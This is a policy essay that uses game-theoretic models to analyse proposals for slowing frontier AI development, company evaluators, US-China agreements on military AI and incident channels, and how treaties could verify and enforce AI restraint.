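In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed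 to the first step, whatever its competitors did, but the other two depend on others joining.

Anthropic's conditions depend on how much it could lose. Evaluators may slow a company a little, but they also help it find its own mistakes and win customers' trust, so Anthropic may benefit from them even if nobody else has any. Slowing down the whole company, however, could lose it the lead. Anthropic therefore seems to be in a harmony game over evaluators and in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma over speed.

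The evaluators matter for the second question too, because a promise to slow down is more credible if someone inside the company can check it. The money spent on them is less persuasive. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is about a tenth of one per cent of the nearly $1 trillion valuation at which the company had reportedly filed to go public, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). A company planning to cheat could afford that as easily as an honest one. It would have more to fear from exposure, which depends on how free the evaluators are to report bad news about a client.

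Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also allow independent evaluators inside. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the plan, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Meta's position is less clear. Some of its employees signed the July letter, and in November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay calling on AI researchers to depart from the "default path", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Wang's warning that people might lose control of superintelligence shows that he thinks the danger is large, but not what Meta would do if its competitors slowed down.

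In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI development must slow down, but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. The first reason would no longer apply if those states verifiably stopped too, but the other two would. He apparently prefers careful development to a halt even if everyone halts, though we can't infer from this whether he would prefer a reckless race to a halt.

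This is the same pattern as in RAND's numbers earlier, where two countries refused to stop but were willing to slow down. It is also in tension with Anthropic's own statement in June that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. The two are compatible if the option is only for emergencies, and Amodei does say Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

Amodei also argues that a company can improve its competitors' behaviour without an agreement. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, good behaviour by one company makes good behaviour more profitable for the rest, much as early solar subsidies made later emissions cuts cheaper. This could work for practices that job applicants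 can see and care about, but it would do less to persuade a competitor to give up a lead worth billions.

### Would a slowdown be a cartel?

Critics suspect commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Fudan University's article notes that the June call for a pause came days after the company's reported filing. The American Conservative argues that the rules Amodei wants would create an AI cartel, because established companies could afford to comply and newcomers could not.

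A company that preferred a slowdown for purely selfish reasons could still be in an assurance game. It would keep to the slowdown as long as it also did better by holding back than by racing alone. The more serious problem is that a cartel is usually a prisoner's dilemma. Its members profit together by producing less, but each could profit more by secretly producing as much as before.

Before a deal to slow down AI development, companies would say much the same things in public whether they wanted to save money or avoid a shared danger, but they would behave differently after it. Suppose that two companies each earn 10 if both slow down, because they save on chips and electricity, and 6 if both race. If only one races, it earns 12 and the other earns 4. Both would like a slowdown, but each would break the deal, as members of a cartel often do, because racing earns more whatever the other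 does. If a race by either company also creates a danger that lowers both payoffs by 5, racing alone is worth 7, racing together 1 and being left behind −1, while slowing down together is still worth 10. This is an assurance game, in which a company should slow down if it is at least 40 per cent sure that the other will.

Cartel members and companies that sincerely wanted safety but did not trust each other would both welcome regulation that punished cheating. Amodei considers rules for all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow down, because the rules would cover companies that won't cooperate voluntarily.

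Support from companies that are behind is somewhat better evidence, because people usually suspect leaders of wanting to freeze the race while they are winning. Karpf describes OpenAI as losing to Anthropic, yet OpenAI backed the plan. But Alberto thinks those two companies dominate the frontier together, so OpenAI might also gain from a freeze that kept others out. Musk and Hassabis had less to gain from such a freeze, but endorsing an essay required no sacrifice from them.

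Another objection is that the danger is exaggerated. The Internet Governance Project (2026) disputes the claim that AI improving its own software will lead to an all-powerful, autonomous system. If its researchers are right, the 5 in the example should be much smaller, and once it falls below 2, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma again.

### Human control of weapons

In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must stay in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This arms control agreement between rivals hardly needed a bargain, because each leader had good reason to keep humans in charge even if the other country did not. A president who let software launch missiles would risk starting a nuclear war by mistake, and his own cities would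 be hit in return. The exception is a government so afraid of a surprise attack on its leaders that it wants a machine to retaliate for them. A public statement by the other side might help in that case.

Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

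Extending the promise from nuclear launches to other weapons changes the incentives. A nuclear power whose submarines can survive an attack gains little by deciding a few minutes sooner, but in a battle between drones or fighter aircraft, the side that decides faster may win. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on what a machine recommends. An army might therefore want to automate even if it were sure its opponent had not (T > R), and more so if its opponent had.

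Cheating would also be hard to detect. A human who approves every target in half a second still counts as "involved", and satellites cannot show how carefully he checked. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The plan need not contradict the promise, but it would give Chinese generals some reason to doubt it.

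### What Washington and Beijing agreed to discuss

The US and Chinese governments agreed in May to start talks on AI. They held the first round in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At a summit in Washington later that month, they promised to continue the talks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China's Foreign Ministry expected the next round in November (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

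Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the US-China dialogue should protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. On 10 November, he said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Ten days later, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

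A government's support for a warning channel is weak evidence of how it sees the AI race. An AI agent built in California might break into a Chinese hospital's computers, and Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack. A quick warning would help both countries, and neither would have to slow its AI development to send one. A government could therefore want such a channel whether it thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or even deadlock.

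Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set up the incident channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. This is a smaller version of the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections, because a report detailed enough to be useful may also expose a weakness. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

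The American position on speed has been much firmer. On the day he met Xi, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would control or stifle the technology. He did not say he would accept limits if China did too, or if inspectors could verify them. Taken literally, this is what a government in deadlock would say. But Trump also told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). He may object to a global regulator but still accept a deal between two countries, or he may accept safety rules only if they don't slow anyone down.

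Trump's public support for joint guardrails was new. He announced the guardrails as technical outages were growing in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. If the outages changed his mind, American policy may respond to visible harm even though it has not responded much to warnings, but two months of changing statements are not enough to establish that.

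### A slowdown that keeps China behind

China has asked for cooperation more often than the United States has, but for a different kind. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also praised open-source AI and offered to help developing countries. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that a Chinese spokesman called the talks with Washington an "important pathway" and asked for the UN to have a central role. A country that is behind gains from rules that spread technology. None of these statements offers to slow down Chinese AI if the Americans slow down theirs.

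China also has reason to distrust American offers. In May Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Amodei's September plan rules out any slowdown that would help Beijing to overtake, and supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

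This suspicion does not require Beijing to want a race for its own sake. Suppose that a careful slowdown would leave China second for good, an outcome it values at 3. If both countries race, China has a 30 per cent chance of coming first, which it values at 10, and otherwise gets 2. Racing is then worth 4.4 before counting the danger, so China would prefer it to the slowdown unless the extra danger reduced that value by more than 1.4. The same deal could be an assurance game for the United States and deadlock for China. A slowdown that gave China a fair chance of catching up would be worth more to Beijing, but Amodei has ruled that out.

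The US and China kept competing while they talked. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. A government that already suspects its rival of a trick will see such restrictions as confirmation, as in the perceptual dilemma Plous described.

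### Reasons that would outlast a rival's restraint

The reasons governments and companies give for continuing are more informative than their calls for cooperation. Only some of those reasons would disappear if every rival verifiably held back.

| Reason for continuing | Who gave it | Would it remain if every rival verifiably held back? |
|---|---|---|
| A company that slows alone will lose to its competitors | Signatories of the July letter | No |
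| Authoritarian states must not build AI first | Amodei | No |
| "Whoever wins SI wins" | Trump | Yes, and winning would be easier |
| Regulation could destroy trillions of dollars of value | Trump | Yes |
| AI could bring great medical and economic benefits | Amodei | Yes |
| American labs must defend the country against dangerous Chinese models | Bessent | Partly, because copies of published models would remain |

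("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

The first two reasons fit an assurance game. Trump's remark about winning fits a prisoner's dilemma better, since the prize would still be there if China stopped. The economic reasons count against a permanent halt, even a mutual one, but much less against the extra year or two that Amodei wants, which would only delay most of the benefits. By this test, the companies' leaders sound more like players in an assurance game than the American government does.

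Trump says that the United States is leading by a lot, and models of unequal rivals disagree about what a country in that position should do. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a country that far ahead should be the more willing to pause, provided it considers losing control bad enough. Goldstein and Salib compare the leader to a runner who starts half a mile from the finish and should keep running. The United States has so far behaved more like the runner, which suggests that its government either doesn't consider losing control bad enough to pause or doubts that slowing down would reduce the danger.

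But people choose the reasons they give to suit their audience. A president who privately feared losing control of AI might still talk about winning in front of voters and investors, and a chief executive who mainly wanted profits might talk about safety. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on optimism about AI, so both have something to lose by sounding too worried.

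### Playing the race

Simulations let researchers watch people make choices that real governments have not yet faced. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants act as the leaders of governments and AI companies. Over four years, the facilitators repeatedly saw players reach international agreements, which also came under strain. They thought that races made the simulated world less stable and that cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe.

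Players often wanted agreements, which counts against deadlock, at least among people willing to spend a day playing such a game. They had difficulty keeping those agreements, which fits both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game with too little trust. These findings are the organisers' observations rather than the results of a controlled experiment, and nobody's country or company was at stake. To tell the two games apart, an organiser could let one team confirm that the other was holding back, then see whether the first team raced anyway.

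## What must an agreement do in each game, and which template does it?

If a country would keep racing even after confirming that its rival had stopped, an agreement has to penalize cheating. If the country would stop too, good evidence of the rival's restraint may be enough. When many countries share the benefit, an agreement also has to reach those that would rather stay outside it.

### Catching a cheat in time

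A treaty can hold in a prisoner's dilemma only if cheating now brings a loss later. Suppose, as in the earlier nuclear example, that two states hold back until one sees the other race, after which both race permanently. A state that keeps the deal gets R in every round. A cheat gets T for the k rounds its rival needs to notice, and P from then on. With δ again the weight of the next round's payoff compared with this round's, keeping the deal and cheating can be compared over all future rounds: keeping the deal is worth R / (1 − δ), and cheating is worth

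(T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k) / (1 − δ)

Keeping the deal is at least as good if R is at least T − δ^k(T − P), or equivalently if

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

T − R is what a cheat gains in each round before its rival notices, and T − P is how far its payoff falls once the rival responds. In RAND's model, when the danger is low (c = 5), T is 77, R is 70 and P is 65. Those payoffs describe a single race, but they can also stand for what a country gets from each year's AI models. The right-hand side, (T − R)/(T − P), is 7/12, or 0.58.

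| Years before the rival notices (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ must be at least | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A race that may end suddenly lowers δ, because a state cannot lose future payoffs if there is no next round. Suppose a government values next year at 95 per cent of this year, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that someone builds a decisive AI system and ends the race. Then δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, and the deal survives a three-year delay in catching a cheat but not a four-year one. If the yearly chance is 30 per cent, δ is 0.67 and the rival must notice within a year. At 40 per cent, even a one-year delay is too long. The calculation also leaves out that cheating improves a state's chance of building the decisive system itself, so the real temptation is probably stronger.

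Inspectors may catch cheats by luck rather than after a fixed delay. If they have a chance q of noticing in any year, the deal holds when

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))

Inspectors need to catch a cheat about 24 per cent of the time if the yearly chance of a sudden end is 10 per cent, and 71 per cent of the time if that chance is 30 per cent.

A treaty can also reduce what a country gains by cheating. If a fine or a loss of chip supplies lowered T from 77 to 73, the right-hand side of the first formula would fall from 0.58 to 0.38. With a 30 per cent chance each year of a sudden end, the deal could then survive a delay of two years instead of one. A penalty of more than 7 would make cheating on a restrained rival unattractive from the start and turn the game into an assurance game.

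In Chicken, an agreement needs a penalty other than racing in reply. In the earlier example where a second racer adds to the danger, T is 77, R is 70, S is 53 and P is 50. The formula gives a threshold of only 0.26, but a cheat has little reason to believe the victim will race in reply, because the victim gets 53 by continuing to hold back and 50 by racing. The victim needs a response that would hurt it less than racing, such as refusing to sell chips to the cheat.

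### Making it safe to sign first

In an assurance game, a treaty has to give each side reason to believe that the other is probably showing restraint. Katzke and Futerman distinguish this from a commitment, which changes a state's payoffs so that it prefers restraint. They doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's fear for its survival, so they rely on verification. They expect verification to matter most at the beginning and trust to grow as each state sees the other comply.

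How much this helps depends on the starting point. Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to cheat or comply, and each year inspectors catch a third of cheats without raising false alarms. After one clean inspection the state is 60 per cent sure that its rival is complying, and after five it is 88 per cent sure. If it needs to be only 60 per cent sure before holding back, it can start after a year, but if it needs 90 per cent, it would have to wait six years, and its rival would have to hold back all that time without knowing whether the state would do the same. This calculation doesn't cover a rival that complies at first and cheats later.

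A treaty can remove the risk of signing first by taking effect only once named states have joined. In RAND's model with c at 20, a state that binds itself immediately gets 70 if its rival follows and 38 if it does not, so it needs to be at least 60 per cent sure that its rival will follow. Under a conditional treaty, a state that signs alone can keep racing until its rival signs, so it gets 50, the same as if neither had signed. In general, signing brings R (the payoff when both cooperate) if the rival also signs and P (the payoff when neither does) if it does not. Refusing always brings P, so if R is greater than P, a state does not need to trust its rival in order to sign.

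A conditional treaty requires trust once it takes effect, because a signatory might cheat in secret. Inspections should therefore begin before the limits bind. In a prisoner's dilemma, both states would sign the same treaty and then want to break it. Only a government in deadlock would have reason to refuse, so refusing a conditional treaty with good inspections would be better evidence of a government's preferences than its speeches are, unless it was holding out for better terms.

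If a treaty can take effect only once certain named states have joined, each of them has a veto, so naming more states makes failure more likely. If three states must join and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so, the treaty has a 51 per cent chance of taking effect. With ten such states, the chance is 11 per cent. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named states to ratify it, and it is still not in force. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by setting a minimum membership without naming any country. An AI treaty could name only the United States and China, provided that neither would race because of what a third country might do.

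### Paying, penalising and helping

When the danger depends on the sum of many countries' efforts, those that would gain most from extra effort can pay for it. Suppose a developer in a third country has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would cost the United States, China and the third country 100 each. The third country could remove the risk at a cost of 8, but it won't, because doing so is worth only 5 to it. Removing the risk is also worth 5 to each of the two powers, so any payment between 3 and 10 would leave all three countries better off if the two powers split it evenly. The Montreal Protocol's richer members made payments of this kind.

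Payments can also encourage other countries to start dangerous projects so that someone will pay them to stop. Penalties avoid this problem, and one is possible in AI because suppliers can withhold chips, cloud computing and the best models. If access to these is worth more than 3 to the third country, the threat of losing it would be enough. As with climate clubs, the suppliers must act together, and carrying out the threat must harm them little enough that they would do it.

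Best-effort goods, such as most published safety research, mainly need money and a rule for sharing the results. Governments could sign a funding contract that, like a treaty with conditional entry into force, binds none of them until all have signed. They would still have to decide what to do with safety methods that also make AI more capable.

If one careless developer can undo everyone else's work, the others should help it when it lacks skill or money, and limit what it can build when it lacks the will. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, provides some of this help by advising governments on how to prevent reactor accidents and protect nuclear fuel from thieves. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) also describes an example of limiting what others can build. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers of nuclear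 technology began to help only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements.

For AI, governments could help weaker companies secure their models and sell advanced chips only to buyers that meet security standards. Chip controls reduce the number of developers that everyone has to rely on. If each developer poses a 5 per cent risk of disaster, as assumed earlier, cutting their number from ten to four would raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 60 to 81 per cent. The controls become less effective when buyers can smuggle chips or train a dangerous model with fewer chips.

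### Telling a dangerous project from ordinary computing

All these agreements need some way to detect cheating. Coe and Vaynman noted that inspectors who can catch a state cheating may also learn how to attack it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make this problem worst. They compare 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms on two qualities, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors must look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how many other secrets inspectors might see.

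| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian use** | Long-range missiles from 1970: best prospects | Warships: limits are possible if inspectors get little access |
| **Hard to tell them apart** | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can accept them | Drones and cyber weapons: hardly any agreements |

Long-range rockets changed position in this table. Talks on a missile freeze failed over inspections in 1964. At the time, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so American negotiators wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. American intelligence could now tell the two apart, and the negotiators stopped asking for inspections.

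Vaynman and Volpe therefore attribute much of the 1972 breakthrough to the rockets, while Coe and Vaynman attribute it to satellites. Both changed in the same few years, so the case cannot show which mattered more. But it suggests that governments could make an AI treaty easier to check by changing how companies build data centres, as well as by improving inspections.

AI in general belongs in the bottom right corner of the table. An office and an army can use the same model, and both are adopting AI quickly. Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all AI would fail, but they think a superintelligence project would be distinguishable and separate from the rest of the economy. Its enormous data centres would make it easy to identify, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet because nobody has it. A government could protect its other secrets by keeping the project's computers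 away from those that run military AI.

A data centre's size may not be enough to identify the project, however. Companies also build huge data centres for commercial models, and a satellite photograph cannot show whether the chips inside are training a superintelligence, training a commercial chatbot or answering customers' questions. A treaty could avoid judging a project's purpose by limiting how much computation anyone may use to train a model, just as SALT I limited launchers. Inspectors would then need to measure computation without learning how the company trains its models. Such a limit would also stop some commercial projects, so the economy would lose more than Katzke and Futerman's argument implies.

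They concede that their case would be weaker if developers could spread training across many sites. Inspectors would then have to enter ordinary data centres, some of which also serve banks, hospitals and armies. Forbidden projects would be harder to recognise, and inspections would reveal more about the centres' other work.

Suppose distributed training reduced the share of cheats that inspectors catch from 90 to 50 per cent. A government that began 50 per cent sure of its rival would then be 67 per cent sure after a clean inspection, instead of 91 per cent. That would still meet the 60 per cent threshold in RAND's example, but not a threshold of 90 per cent. In a prisoner's dilemma, the harm would come from detecting cheating later. With the payoffs above, catching a cheat after five years instead of one raises the necessary δ from 0.58 to 0.90.

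### Can the winner promise restraint?

Inspections show what a rival is doing now, but a country that is behind may worry more about what the leader will do after it wins. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals in advance that it would not abuse the power it gains from AI. They consider a future in which AI gives the United States enough power to threaten other countries' survival, or in which rivals believe it will. That fear could lead rivals to attack first.

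They identify two difficulties. The first, the power shift problem, is that a penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions can change with a new government or with the temptation of power itself. Reputation offers limited protection, because other countries can punish a broken promise only if they still have some leverage. In the formula above, a country with a decisive lead no longer has to fear falling from T to P, so patience cannot make it keep its promise.

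Spending money in advance would not prove good intentions either, because an aggressive leader could copy the sacrifice, as a greedy state could in Kydd's model. Suppose domination is worth 50 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and a rival's preventive attack would do 20 in damage to either. A restrained leader would spend up to 20 to avoid the attack, and an aggressive one up to 70. For the promise to be credible, the penalty for breaking it must be at least 50.

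One of Patell and Guest's ideas is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. It could still use them remotely, but would lose them if it attacked a rival. The chips would have to be worth more to it than domination, and a country able to defeat its rival might also be able to take them back by force. Another possibility is to build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. Rivals would need to know that nobody had removed the refusal or trained another system in secret, and that these systems would not help build a successor without the same limits. Giving Congress more control over first strikes would be easier, but probably not enough on its own.

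Rivals may not need complete reassurance about American intentions, because they are also unsure whether a decisive lead is possible and who would gain it. Suppose a rival rates the harm from American domination at 100, and the harm from an attack that was sure to prevent it at 20. The rival should attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 per cent. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive lead, and thinks the United States is equally likely to abuse or respect its rivals, the chance is 50 per cent. But if it also thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that such a lead is possible, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would be the one to gain it, the chance of domination falls to 15 per cent and the rival should not attack. Those two doubts could disappear as AI improves, which is when reassurance matters most.

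A credible promise by both sides would also reduce the temptation to race. Suppose it lowered the winner's prize in RAND's model from 100 to 90 and raised the loser's from 40 to 70. Accelerating would then add only 4 to a country's expected prize instead of 12. With c at 5, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game, though each side would have to be at least 80 per cent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself.

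### What three proposals assume

Stafford and Trager's proposal is for a race in which countries would cheat if they could get away with it. In their working paper, a leader and a laggard each decide whether to pay for AI research. Discoveries come at random, some cause accidents that hurt both countries, and research eventually produces a transformative system that gives its owner a lasting advantage. Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares one older discovery whenever it makes a new one. The gap between them stays the same, so either can punish cheating by returning to the race.

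Paying a laggard not to race can work less well than sharing discoveries with it. Suppose the leader would stop paying once it was five discoveries ahead, because the laggard could no longer catch up. Knowing this, the laggard would resume racing when it was four behind. The leader would then have no reason to pay when it was three ahead, and the same reasoning applies to every smaller lead, so the deal would fail from the start. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to resume racing remains believable.

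In one of the paper's examples, the deal works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more, the leader prefers not to share. Higher stakes can make this kind of deal easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1, the deal fails whatever the size of the lead, because the leader has less to fear from a race and prefers not to share.

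For some parameter values, the deal holds even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is secretly doing research, because that research costs money and may cause an accident that reveals it. But the deal holds only if each discovery has a small chance of ending the race. The risk of a sudden end is the same problem that lowers δ.

Stafford and Trager see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft, and the final version promised them civilian nuclear technology. Studies they cite find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one also finds that countries in the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Shared AI discoveries could be even harder to confine to peaceful uses. China would also have to accept that the United States would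 build the transformative system first, so it would need the kind of promise that Patell and Guest say is hard to make credible.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes a general convention with separate protocols on particular problems. This looks more like the ozone treaties, in which the Vienna Convention of 1985 set out general aims and the Montreal Protocol later added specific limits. The proposed AI protocol on safety and security would divide AI systems into four levels.

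| Risk | Proposed rule | Problem the rule fits |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No international rules | None that needs a treaty |
| Higher | Licences based on common safety standards | Weakest effort, or a sum of small risks |
| Very high | Development only in a joint international laboratory | A race between states |
| Extreme | A ban until adequate safety measures exist | A race between states, or one careless developer |

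The proposal therefore does not depend on a single game. A joint laboratory like the one Goldstein and Salib proposed would make cheating less tempting. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start with a core group of countries but eventually want every country to obey the safety protocol. That makes sense if any country could build a dangerous system, but a careful core group can protect itself from careless outsiders only if it can pay them or control their supplies.

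Cass-Beggs and colleagues also want countries to share the economic benefits of AI, and to promise this before anyone has received them. One proposal they cite would have AI companies give away profits above a level such as 1 per cent of world output. Companies may agree more readily while such profits are only a possibility. But the power shift problem that arises with weapons also applies here, because companies that later earned such profits would be powerful enough to resist paying.

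A moratorium on superintelligence assumes that countries prefer a mutual halt to a race and would not build it while the others held back. If so, they mainly need evidence that the others have stopped. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of stopping AI development, argued for much stronger enforcement in a 2023 TIME article, saying that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre even at the risk of war. Katzke and Futerman think little enforcement would be needed once political leaders understood the danger, since no country would want to start a race that could destroy it.

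They could be right about those leaders and still underestimate the need for enforcement, because a moratorium must also cover governments that think superintelligence is safe. Such a government may find building more attractive if it has evidence that everyone else has stopped. The threat of an attack might deter it, but would carry the same risk of war as MAIM, the plan to prevent a race through mutual sabotage.

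A moratorium may also face deadlock where a slowdown would not. In RAND's model with c at 20, both countries would rather race than halt, but would have accepted careful development. A moratorium could be more acceptable to such countries if it set clear conditions for ending, as CIGI's proposed ban would. But they would have to agree on what counts as safe, and a country that was behind would have reason to keep raising the standard.

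### Does it make sense to ask which game it is?

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) objects to sorting international problems into different games. Scholars who do so have to decide how each state ranks the outcomes, and he thinks that decision already contains most of the argument. In his view, nearly all cooperation has the same two stages. States first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, because each side prefers different ones. They then have to enforce the agreement, which he models as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

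Patience makes a treaty easier to enforce, but it can also make one harder to agree on, because patient states are more willing to wait for better terms. Suppose that, compared with racing, a state would gain 12 a year from its preferred treaty and 8 from its rival's. If it holds out for a year, it gives up 8 for a one in four chance of gaining 4 more in every later year. With δ at 0.8, that chance is worth 4, so the state should accept its rival's treaty now. With δ at 0.9, it is worth 9, so the state should hold out. If both states hold out, they will keep racing. Fearon thinks this may explain the early arms competition of the Cold War better than the theory that a long future encourages cooperation.

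In AI, the prospect that the race could end suddenly makes a treaty harder to enforce but gives both sides a reason to settle quickly. A treaty that made the race slower and more predictable could last longer, but it might also make later talks about its terms harder.

Fearon's objection is strong because agreements change the game. The same two countries can be in deadlock over a halt and in an assurance game over a slowdown, so which game they are in depends on what "holding back" would mean. A joint laboratory, a trade penalty or a believable promise by the likely winner can also change the game.

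But enforcement is not always a prisoner's dilemma, as it is in his model. If the danger is great enough, neither country wants to cheat if the other complies, and the main difficulties are agreeing on terms and checking compliance. The games can still help test a draft treaty by asking what each country would gain from breaking it if the others complied. The table matches each answer to a remedy, and a single treaty may need several.

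| Structure | Why cooperation fails | Remedy | Nuclear or climate precedent | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma between two rivals | Each gains by cheating a restrained partner | Fast detection and a credible response | SALT I, with satellites watching launchers | Stafford and Trager's sharing deal |
| Assurance game | Each doubts that the other will hold back | Inspections and conditional entry into force | The INF Treaty's inspections | A verified limit on computation for training |
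| Chicken | Each hopes that the other will give way | Penalties that do not require racing | No close match in these treaties | Cutting off a cheat's chip supply |
| Deadlock | At least one side prefers the race | Different terms | No limits until the terms change | Slower development instead of a halt |
| Public good: sum of efforts | Others receive most of the benefit | Payments, clubs and trade penalties | The Montreal Protocol | Paying or penalising countries with risky developers |
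| Public good: best effort | Each waits for another to pay | Joint funding and shared results | Early solar subsidies, whose benefits spread | Jointly funded safety research |
| Public good: weakest effort | One careless member can undo the others' work | Help and supply controls | IAEA safety advice and conditions on nuclear exports | Help with model security and conditions on chip sales |
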